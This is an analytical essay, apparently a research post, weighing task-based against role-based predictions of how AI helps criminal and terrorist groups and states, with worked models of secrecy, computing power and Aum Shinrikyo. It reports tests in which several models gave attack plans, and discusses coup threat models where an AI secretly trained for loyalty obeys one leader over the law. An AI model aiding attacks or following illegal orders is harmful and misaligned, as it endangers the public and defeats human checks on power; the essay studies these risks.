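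Independent evidence usually confirms that an operation existed, but not what AI contributed to it. Microsoft published a report on one of the Russian espionage group's methods in July 2026, and investigators who track the Wagner Group gave Anthropic the tip that led to the radio operator in the Central African Republic. Victims and journalists can often establish who attacked whom, but they rarely have the records to tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote a piece of code.

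Statements that an operation "would have required a team" need care because they compare a real operation with a hypothetical one. Without AI, the hacktivist might have recruited four friends, attacked five targets instead of 42, or given up. AI would have replaced recruits only in the first case. In the second, it would have made the campaign larger, and in the third, it would have made the campaign possible. Those effects may be just as serious, but they are not role substitution.

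Insiders' accounts also differ from company records in how much of a job AI does. The insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues and by Juelich mostly described AI as a tool or an adviser, though both sets of interviews revealed new positions for people who understood it. Anthropic's cases include many more examples of AI doing most of a job. This may be partly because many insiders were describing older models. It is probably also because Anthropic picked out striking uses of its product, while the interviewers asked about whole organisations in which AI was one tool among many.

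Payrolls, recruitment messages and testimony from defectors would be better evidence of which roles AI has filled than another count of AI-written messages. Investigators who seize a fraud ring's records could check whether it stopped advertising for translators after it began to use AI, and whether its existing translators left or moved to other work. They could also look for jobs the ring had never managed to fill. The Chinese religious affairs office is the closest to such a case, and it would be far more informative if its staff numbers for the two periods were published.

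## What does each method predict for small groups?

The two methods differ mainly in which harms they predict will grow first. Task-based reasoning predicts that small groups will gain little until AI can supply a rare skill, and that the risk of a catastrophe will then rise sharply. Role-based reasoning predicts that fraud, hacking, propaganda and conventional attacks will grow earlier and more steadily, because AI can fill ordinary positions long before it can replace a rare expert. Both predictions could come true, since they concern different harms.

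### The missing expert

The task-based prediction builds on Karnofsky's point that few people both have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon and want to use one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if AI assistants gave the required skills to "orders of magnitude more people", the risk would rise by orders of magnitude too. That holds only if the newly skilled people are as likely to try as those who already had the skills, and Righetti's bioterrorism model assumes they are less likely to.

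The rise could be sharp because probably only a few groups are close to having the skill. Suppose 1,000 groups want a particular weapon. Five have a scientist who lacks one skill, 50 have a member with a relevant degree, and 945 have neither. A model that can help only the scientists makes five groups capable. A better one adds the next 50, and a model that can coach beginners adds the other 945. The last improvement may raise test scores no more than the earlier ones, but it adds about 17 times as many groups as the first two combined.

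Today's models may be near the start of that sequence. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about sophisticated actors than novices. They thought that, with AI, a disgruntled virology researcher was more likely to succeed than an untrained person.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars outside the great powers might increase the danger of catastrophic terrorism. It rates AI-assisted planning as likely to make such attacks more successful, with moderate confidence. It rates AI-enabled coordination as only a "realistic possibility" as a cause of the increased danger, with low confidence. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that for the worst attacks, help with tasks such as planning matters more than help with running a group.

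### The missing staff

Small groups lack working hours as well as skills. Suppose five extremists each give their group 20 hours a week. Handling money, answering messages and looking for recruits take 60 of the 100 hours, which leaves 40 for propaganda. If AI does 90% of the work on each article or video, the group can produce ten times as many. If AI also halves the time that the other tasks take, the group has 70 hours for propaganda and can produce 17.5 times as many. None of this work requires a rare skill. However, the fake news sites in Anthropic's report show that more articles do not necessarily reach more readers.

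In their CSIS analysis, Byman and Subrahmanian expect effects of this kind. They doubt AI will transform terrorism overnight, but expect it to lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning. Broekaert and Clarke, two terrorism researchers, add that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised and inspire many attackers who act in their name. Tools that make an attack easier to prepare are especially useful to these attackers, who have no headquarters staff to help them.

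The growth could include conventional violence. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst argues that AI companies focus on weapons of mass destruction even though terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Brobst compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris, which killed 130, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. AI can help with all of these. But a married couple carried out the first attack, while three coordinated teams carried out the second. Even if AI had improved the couple's plan, they would still have lacked the people for an attack like the one in Paris.

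### Why secret groups stay small

Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), examines why finding staff is harder for a violent secret organisation than for a legitimate business, which can advertise. Each recruit adds capacity, but may betray the group or attack the wrong target. Leaders can reduce disobedience by demanding reports and keeping accounts, but the police can use those records if they find them.

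In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) looked for these problems in 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups. Fifty-seven described significant conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did, and 25 described monitoring that put the group's security at risk. The true shares may be higher, since memoirists have little reason to include paperwork that wouldn't interest their readers.

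The records could be mundane. In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander reprimanded an explosives expert who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest. Records could also be very damaging if police found them. In 1986, French police found a large store of documents belonging to the Basque group ETA, and French and Spanish police used them to plan a series of raids. The next year, French police caught one of ETA's leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

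Leaders often cannot dismiss an unreliable member, because few people are willing to become terrorists and each replacement brings new risks. AI agents weaken this trade-off because they add capacity without adding people who might join a rival faction, steal travel money or testify in court.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. If each of n members has a chance p of exposing the group in a year, and these chances are independent, then

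chance of staying hidden for a year = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 3%. A group of 40 then has a 30% chance of staying hidden for a year, and a group of 12 has a 69% chance. In the fraud example, AI let about 12 people do the work of 40, so the ring could more than double its chance of staying hidden for the year.

How a leader uses this advantage depends on the aim. A leader planning a single attack that takes a fixed amount of work has reason to use fewer people. A gang that wants as much money as possible has less reason to shrink. If a gang of n members earns in proportion to its size, but only while hidden, its expected earnings are proportional to n × 0.97ⁿ, which is highest at about 33 members. AI that multiplies every member's output doesn't change that number, so the gang would do better to keep its members and commit more fraud.

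Real members do not all carry the same risk. A founder's old friends are probably safer than the fortieth recruit, so AI that replaces the last recruits would improve secrecy more than the model predicts.

### When the AI provider is a witness

An AI provider can also expose a group, because a group that uses a commercial model sends its plans to a company that may keep records, notice a pattern and call the police. But the 12-person ring would be as vulnerable as a 40-person ring without AI only if the provider had a 57% chance of exposing it each year.

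However, that comparison is wrong for a group that could never have recruited the other 28 people. Without AI, it would have had 12 members and a 69% chance of staying hidden. Using AI gives it more capacity, but if the provider has a 20% chance of exposing it, its chance of staying hidden falls to 56%.

Published tests provide more evidence about whether models refuse to help than about whether providers notice misuse. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office obtained viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The ICCT analysis cites a test of 27 models by Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third gave answers that would help terrorists. These results suggest that refusals are unreliable, but a provider could still review the conversation afterwards, and the police could find it on a suspect's phone.

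AI agents may also recreate the record-keeping problem that Shapiro describes. An arrested courier knows only part of an operation, but an account that coordinates a team of agents could contain all of the operation's messages, payments and plans. The leader could delete the history regularly, but the agents would then have no record of what they had done and would be harder to control.

If a group runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, no provider sees the conversations, though investigators may still find them if they seize the computers. The group has to buy equipment and find somebody to maintain it. Even a weaker model may be good enough for translation and routine messages, so open-weight models could make ordinary roles easy to fill in secret well before they can replace a rare expert.

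### Aum Shinrikyo as a test case

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, around two dozen properties and millions of dollars for its weapons programmes. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues later interviewed key members, including some on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their study, summarises it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

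Advocates of the task-based view often use this case. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that the cult had plenty of resources but understood its weapons poorly, and that technical help would have made its attacks far more lethal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a similar group with AI could do much more damage. The head of the cult's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but lacked practical experience with the bacteria the cult tried to use.

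The cult's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, source of money and need for secrecy. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that the chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. The biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody. These shared conditions can't easily explain the difference in harm, so the biological work itself was probably harder for the group. Bleek also considers tacit knowledge more important for work with living organisms.

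But Bleek argues that the cult's biological programme faced several obstacles, and that if it had overcome the first, others would probably have stopped it. AI that supplied only the hardest step would have left the other obstacles in place.

A role-based analyst would ask which roles the cult had failed to fill. The cult put a virologist in charge of work that needed a bacteriologist, perhaps because it had to choose from its trusted members. It also had nobody with the authority to stop a failing project. In 1990, members released large quantities of a product around Tokyo even though it had shown no effect on mice. Management was also erratic. After the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

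AI could have given the cult some of the bacteriologist's knowledge without requiring it to trust an outsider. It might also have pointed out that the tests had failed, but that would have helped only if somebody had listened. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, concluded from the failures that the US had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to mislead groups like his. A leader who reasons this way might dismiss an AI's warnings too.

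Aum had thousands of members, so a lack of ordinary staff does not explain its failure. But only about a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the crimes, and others who helped often may not have known what they were helping with. Its trusted staff was therefore small, and the case supports the role-based prediction only if the analyst counts trusted people rather than all members.

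Secrecy was also less of a constraint than in the simple model. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. A large group can survive for years if the authorities do not follow up on what they find.

Sources disagree about what limited the subway attack. *AI and Cheap Weapons* blames the quality of the chemical. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out how and where to release it. If Manheim is right, the cult lacked an operations planner as well as scientific skill. Most tests of AI and biological weapons cover design and production more than operations. Aum was also so unusual that neither method should rely on it heavily.

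### What AI staff do not supply

AI agents don't supply physical labour, premises, materials or money. Aum's rank and file helped to staff its production facilities, and the cult paid for the buildings and equipment. A group of five with excellent AI advice would save on wages, but it would still have to pay rent and either do the physical work itself or hire people who might ask questions. *AI and Cheap Weapons* similarly argues that a group with free expertise still could not afford the industrial plant needed for nuclear weapons.

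These limits affect some harmful activities much more than others. Fraud, propaganda and hacking need little more than computers and a way to receive money, so AI can do a large share of the work, whereas a physical weapon needs everything on the list. This is the main reason to expect small groups to increase their ordinary harmful activity first, even if AI becomes equally good at the desk work for both kinds of activity.

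The need for trust also limits how much AI can help a small group. An AI agent can write to a stranger for months, but it can't vouch for a new member on the basis of a shared childhood or years in prison together. AI also doesn't give a group the wish to cause mass harm, though AI-written propaganda might persuade a few more people to join such a group.

### Why do trained people so rarely attack?

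The strongest evidence against a sharp rise in risk is that many people already have relevant training and almost none of them attack anyone. US universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If motive or materials are the main limit, AI that removes the need for training may add little risk.

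Past warnings also deserve some scepticism. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) cites predictions by senior US figures that a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would happen within five or ten years. The predicted attack had not happened by the time the review appeared, about 25 years after Aum was active.

But the record of trained people is weaker evidence than it looks. At 10,000 biology PhDs a year, 25 years produces 250,000 people. If none of them has ever attempted a mass-casualty attack, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 12 per million, which would be 3,000 people among 250 million adults. The record therefore cannot rule out a few thousand people who would try if AI gave them the skill, though it doesn't show that they exist either. A biology PhD is also not the same as the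 ability to make a weapon.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience. They recommend developing detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened and then estimating their likelihood. This helps when there are few past cases, as with biological attacks, but a vivid scenario can also make an unlikely event seem probable. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks, which makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the barrier at all.

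### Observations that would favour one prediction

Some developments would be much more likely under one prediction than the other.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A group with no specialist carries out an attack that used to require one | The task-based prediction is right about the main barrier |
| Beginners gain little from several generations of models, then a great deal from the next | Risk can rise sharply, as the task-based prediction expects |
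| Small groups commit more fraud and extortion with familiar methods | AI is adding labour before rare skills |
| Seized records show groups ceasing to recruit translators or programmers after adopting AI | AI is replacing recruits, as the role-based prediction expects |
| Good open-weight models spread, but small groups do no more than before | Labour was not what held them back |
| Beginners succeed in trials, but attacks stay as rare as ever | Motive, materials or policing matters more than skill |

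An increase in familiar attacks would show that AI had lowered the number of people needed to start a gang only if new gangs were responsible for the increase. The last observation would also take years to establish, because attacks are so rare that a decade without one might be luck.

Public forecasts can make such comparisons fairer because forecasters commit to an answer in advance. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, contains nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI may happen. Its authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members.

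In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an interview by Pazzanese (2026), Casper defines "major" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. That forecast would be wrong if they used a well-protected closed model, so it tests whether safeguards matter. It does little to distinguish between the task-based and role-based predictions, because either kind of model could act as a scientific adviser or as a team of clerks.

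The definition also affects which prediction the evidence will seem to support. By Transformer's count, the Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, so a similar attack with AI would meet the definition. A thousand additional frauds of $500,000 each would cost victims $500 million but would not count, because none is terrorism or close to the threshold. If the role-based prediction is right, much of the early harm will come from crimes like these, and people watching for the first major attack will miss it.

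To tell which prediction a major attack supports, investigators would need to know more than its size. They would need to establish how many people took part, what training they had and what they asked the AI to do. An attack by five beginners who relied on AI for the science would support the task-based prediction, while an attack by five trained people who used AI to do the work of thirty would support the role-based one.

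## What does each method predict for states?

A state can advertise for staff, pay them for decades and forbid them to leave, so most of the obstacles that keep criminal and terrorist groups small hardly affect it. Task-based reasoning therefore predicts that AI will add little to a state's power, except at the frontier of human knowledge. Role-based reasoning predicts large gains, because governments rarely have as many analysts, hackers, inspectors and clerks as they could use. The two methods' predictions are most similar for poorer states, which have plenty of people but lack specialists.

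### Experts a state already has

Governments have used force to obtain scientists' expertise. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Stalin's secret police arrested microbiologists in the 1930s and made them work in prison groups, which gave the state their expertise at little cost.

AI that explains known science is worth little to such an employer. If a state laboratory already completes a known step in 95% of attempts, perfect advice would add only five percentage points. But if the laboratory has a 2% chance of solving a problem that nobody has solved, AI that raised the chance to 10% would make success five times as likely. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons and world-leading specialists, follows similar reasoning.

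*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes how AI might help make new discoveries. Its example is a team of six mathematicians looking for a new way to break codes. The team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps $1 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each idea had only a one in 10,000 chance of working, there would be an almost 10% chance that at least one worked. The paper concludes that strategic advantage may soon depend more on computing power than on scarce experts.

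The code-breaking example works because a computer can easily check a code-breaking method. A new weapon needs physical tests, which are slow, expensive and hard to hide, so a thousand AI-generated designs might only add to the backlog of designs waiting to be tested.

### Staff a state has never had enough of

Governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could let a leader do so, for example by watching more people or enforcing laws selectively against opponents.

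Suppose a security service has 2,000 analysts, each of whom can review 50 people's files a day. In a country of 20 million adults, they can review each person about once every 200 days. If AI does 95% of the work on each file, the same analysts can review everyone every ten days. But if one review in a hundred raises a suspicion, the service now has 20,000 suspects a day instead of 1,000, and police officers still have to visit them.

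The Chinese religious affairs office that Anthropic described may be an early case of this kind. The annual threat assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) also supports part of the role-based prediction. It reports that AI helps analysts make sense of very large datasets quickly, and that armed forces have used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and streamline decisions.

With AI, poorer states could fill specialist roles for which they failed to recruit people. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1999), Iranian recruiters reportedly offered former Soviet bioweapons scientists up to $5,000 a month. Senior scientists in Russia then earned about $100 a month, when they were paid at all. Most of those approached refused, although Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. Few Russians wanted to leave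 family and friends for an unfamiliar country, even for much more money.

Some may have helped foreign programmes without moving, by email and fax, which the article calls "moonlighting by modem". AI is better suited to this role of remote adviser than to any other.

Task-based reasoning predicts a gain here too, because the missing expert may be the bottleneck. A poor state is also more likely than a terrorist cell to have the laboratories, technicians and time to act on good advice. The main reason to expect a smaller effect is that a state has other ways to get the expert's knowledge, including theft, so AI adds less. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, North Korea uses cyber espionage to obtain what its weapons programmes lack.

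### Biopreparat's 40,000 staff

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, in the early 1970s to hide work on biological weapons. It employed some 40,000 people, about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers, according to figures that Issues in Science and Technology attributes to Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science. Alibek put the whole Soviet programme, including the military and several ministries, at about 70,000 people. These are a defector's estimates, and other published figures for Biopreparat range from about 32,000 to at least 50,000.

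No published staff list divides these people by whether their work was cognitive or physical, but the kinds of work they did give a rough idea. Choosing research topics, designing experiments, analysing results, reading foreign journals, buying equipment and keeping personnel files were largely cognitive. Running experiments, looking after animals, operating production plants, testing weapons, repairing machines and guarding buildings were largely physical. Many roles combined the two. For example, a scientist who designed an experiment might also have to run it.

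Suppose the 9,000 scientists and engineers spent half their time on desk work, the other 31,000 people spent 15% of theirs on it, and AI could do 80% of all desk work. AI would then do the work of about 7,300 people. With one supervisor for every ten people replaced, Biopreparat would still need about 33,400 of its 40,000 staff. By the same formula, the invented fraud ring needed less than a third of its members. So even a role-based analyst should expect AI to shrink a large weapons programme much less than a fraud ring, unless robots can also do the physical work.

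Production explains much of the difference. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts at least seven or eight plants that were ready to start mass production before a major war. AI could help plan and schedule the work at such plants but could not staff them.

Biopreparat also shows that a large staff does not guarantee new weapons. It was meant to apply genetic engineering, yet Leitenberg reports that in 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of genetically unmodified strains. This fits the task-based view that hard problems at the edge of knowledge hold states back. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Soviet biology had fallen behind and the programme suffered from rigid management and secrecy, so better specialists might not have been enough.

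Replacing staff with AI could help a state to keep a secret, but a government that controls the borders, the police and the press needs this much less than a criminal gang does. The Soviet state hid the full scale of its programme from outsiders until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. For 70,000 people to have even a 30% chance of keeping a secret for 17 years, each of them must have only about a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it in any year. In the earlier model of a criminal gang, that chance was 3%.

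### State weapons programmes in 2026

The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that most states with chemical and biological weapons programmes have developed them for limited uses, such as targeted killings and special operations, and that some have also pursued, maintained or expanded larger battlefield capabilities. It expects some states to replenish stockpiles, modernise production and develop delivery systems. It judges that China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional biological agents.

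If that is right, AI help with making a known weapon would add little for these three countries. AI could still help them modernise production, which takes a lot of ordinary engineering and purchasing. It could also help them develop novel agents, which the assessment considers a possible result of advances in biotechnology.

The assessment's pages on weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI, although it says elsewhere that AI could aid weapons design. Defense One (2026) notes that this year's edition treats AI as shaping many threats, and that the 2024 edition said AI might contribute to new chemical weapons. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, also expect that AI could give states more sophisticated or destabilising weapons. The omission is only weak evidence against that possibility,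 because the public assessment leaves out classified findings and mainly covers the coming year.

Neither method explains why a government that has such weapons does or does not use them. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that Russia has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022, but expects Russia to keep observing the norm against large-scale use unless the war changes significantly. That limit is a political decision, so more scientists or clerks would not remove it.

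### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* applies role substitution to the state. Rulers need soldiers to use force and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse, resign or alert others. AI could do all of a soldier's listed tasks and remove this check on power, but no coverage figure would show the loss because refusal is not a listed task.

The argument depends on five premises: that people restrain rulers by refusing to cooperate, that AI can do the work of the people who might refuse, that governments will give it that work, that it will obey one person rather than the law, and that nobody else will be able to stop that person.

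History reasonably supports the premise about refusal. Even the Soviet Union had to persuade its weapons scientists. Those interviewed by Zilinskas and Leitenberg all said they had attended KGB briefings, which falsely claimed that the United States was still developing biological weapons. But people often obey. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all of which relied on human supporters.

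AI would make a coup easier by reducing the number of people a plotter has to win over. If each commander independently has an even chance of joining, a plotter who needs ten commanders will get all of them about once in a thousand attempts, while one who needs two will get both once in four. Real commanders watch one another and tend to back the side they expect to win, so the true difference is probably smaller.

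Whether AI can do the work depends on the role. Forethought assumes AI that outperforms top human experts and controls robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025, it described such systems as far beyond those of the time. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production, but a robot that costs little to run may still not fight competently. Officials work mostly at desks, so AI could replace many of them sooner than soldiers. An elected leader who weakens the courts or the electoral commission from within may therefore become a danger earlier than a general with an army of robots.

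Armed forces would also have to adopt these systems. Forethought expects rivalry between countries to push them to do so, and points out that a coup does not require a fully automated army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when other units did not intervene. This makes the argument more plausible, but the plotter would then depend on those other units, and soldiers who would accept a coup by fellow officers might fight one that relied on machines.

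The premise about obedience is the most uncertain. Forethought expects pressure to make AI follow the law, and does not assume that AI will obey a leader blindly by default. It worries that laws and orders can conflict, that leaders can demand priority for their own commands, and that someone might secretly train a system to be loyal to them. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders could be a stronger check than soldiers, whom a ruler can threaten or bribe.

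However, copies of one model tend to make the same decision. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 10% chance of refusing an order, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If 1,000 copies of a model all respond alike and the model has a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that none will refuse. The design of one model could therefore have more effect on whether an order is refused than the consciences of 1,000 soldiers.

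Finally, other people may have AI too. Forethought considers the danger greatest when one project is far ahead and a few people control its best systems. It recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person be able to command enough of it to seize power. These measures seem useful even if the rest of the argument is wrong, because they also protect against ordinary faults and theft.

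*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that anyone plots to seize power. It argues that states and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. If AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Every step could be legal and popular, so rules against coups would not prevent this loss of influence.

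Two objections are that governments already support many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners, and that a state can live partly on resource income and remain democratic, as Norway has done with oil. Both show that a government's need for workers is not the only thing that protects people. But neither case shows what would happen if a state needed almost nobody's labour, because pensioners live among workers on whom the state depends, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil.

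Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the losses would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to protect their position. This is plausible, but voters who lost their jobs might also vote to tax or restrict AI while they still had the power. It is hard to tell from the argument which process would be faster.

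### Computing power as a limit on staff

A state cannot employ an unlimited number of AI workers, because each one needs computing power for as long as it works:

number of AI workers = available computing power ÷ computing power each worker needs

Suppose Country A has a million AI chips and Country B has 50,000, and each government can use a tenth of them. If one chip can run ten AI clerks, A's government can run a million clerks and B's 50,000. If running one AI researcher that explores many ideas at once takes five chips, A can run 20,000 researchers and B 1,000. If better software halved the number of chips each AI needs, all four numbers would double, and A's lead in clerks would grow from 950,000 to 1.9 million.

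This favours large, rich states in any contest that depends on total effort, such as code-breaking or weapons research. The smaller state may still gain more in proportion to its size. If B has 25,000 human officials, 50,000 AI clerks would triple its workforce, whereas a million AI clerks would expand a government workforce of two million by only half.

The United States has a large lead in computing power, though the size of the lead depends on what one measures. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contained. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips,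 with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about two countries, since China may spread its chips across more sites. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the total computing power of the chips each company produces. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares national data-centre capacity, at over 24 gigawatts for China and 56 for the United States, including data centres that do no AI work.

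| Comparison | Chinese figure as a share of the American one |
|---|---|
| Computing power at Horinger and Colossus 2 | 7% |
| Computing power of chips from Huawei and Nvidia | About 4% |
| Capacity of all data centres in each country | About 43% |

The chip figures overstate the national gap to the extent that Nvidia sells to other countries and China uses foreign chips or chips from other Chinese makers. The data-centre figures probably understate it, because Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity. The gap in chips is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its 2028 domestic supply of the specialised memory it needs, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

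A shortage of chips would limit AI researchers long before it limited AI clerks. At the invented rate of ten clerks per chip, Horinger could run 810,000 of them, enough for several large ministries. Colossus 2 could run about 11 million, but few governments have enough administrative work for that many. China's disadvantage in chips therefore matters much less for surveillance, translation and administration than for the work that task-based reasoning emphasises, such as testing huge numbers of scientific ideas.

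### Obstacles inside government

A government may not be able to use the chips in its country. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, and private companies build the leading American models. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs. They blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement, and considered China's armed forces more closely integrated with its AI companies. China may therefore be able to start using a smaller stock of chips sooner.

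Delays are a bigger disadvantage when models improve quickly. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks in seven months. A ministry that takes two years to approve a model would be using one several generations old, although it might still be good enough for translation or filing.

Secrecy also complicates a state's use of AI. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet Union classified its biological programme more highly than its nuclear one, and that Biopreparat's own managers did not learn about high-level decisions. An AI system confined to one compartment of such a programme would be less useful, but if it had access to everything, a single spy or software flaw could expose the whole programme.

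Private developers can also refuse a government's business, limit what their models do or notice misuse. A state can avoid depending on them by running a downloadable model on its own computers, as the surveillance platform in Mali does. But the poorer states that would gain most from extra specialists have a harder time finding engineers to maintain such a model.

Physical work limits weapons programmes the most. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take about ten years, and that the first submarine of a new class will take from 2020 to 2031 to build. AI that speeds up only the desk work leaves the rest of that time unchanged. A propaganda office or a tax authority has no such delay, so role substitution should appear there first.

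### Observations that would separate the predictions

Staff records would be the most direct evidence. If a security service investigated ten times as many people with the same number of analysts, using methods it already knew, AI would be adding labour, as the role-based method predicts. If ministries bought powerful models but their output and staffing barely changed over several years, a shortage of desk labour had probably not been holding them back. Researchers would have to allow for new laws and budgets, which can also change how many people a service investigates.

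The task-based prediction would gain support if weapons programmes in states with strong scientific staff made discoveries they had failed to make for years, while their production and staff numbers stayed much the same. Faster purchasing, more parallel projects and larger stocks of familiar weapons would point to role substitution instead. As with a terrorist attack, investigators would also need to know what people had asked the AI to do.

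A poorer state that suddenly mastered a specialised technology would fit both predictions, so its recruitment would be more informative than its success. If it stopped trying to hire foreign specialists and still made progress without stolen designs or help from an ally, AI had probably filled their roles. If it kept making generous offers to scientists abroad, its officials evidently did not think AI could adequately replace them.

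For the argument about coups, a strike or mass resignation by officials would give the clearest warning. The government still depends on its officials if courts, tax offices and police services stop working when they walk out. If AI kept those services running, the government would have lost one of its practical reasons to listen to its officials, even if nobody had planned a coup.
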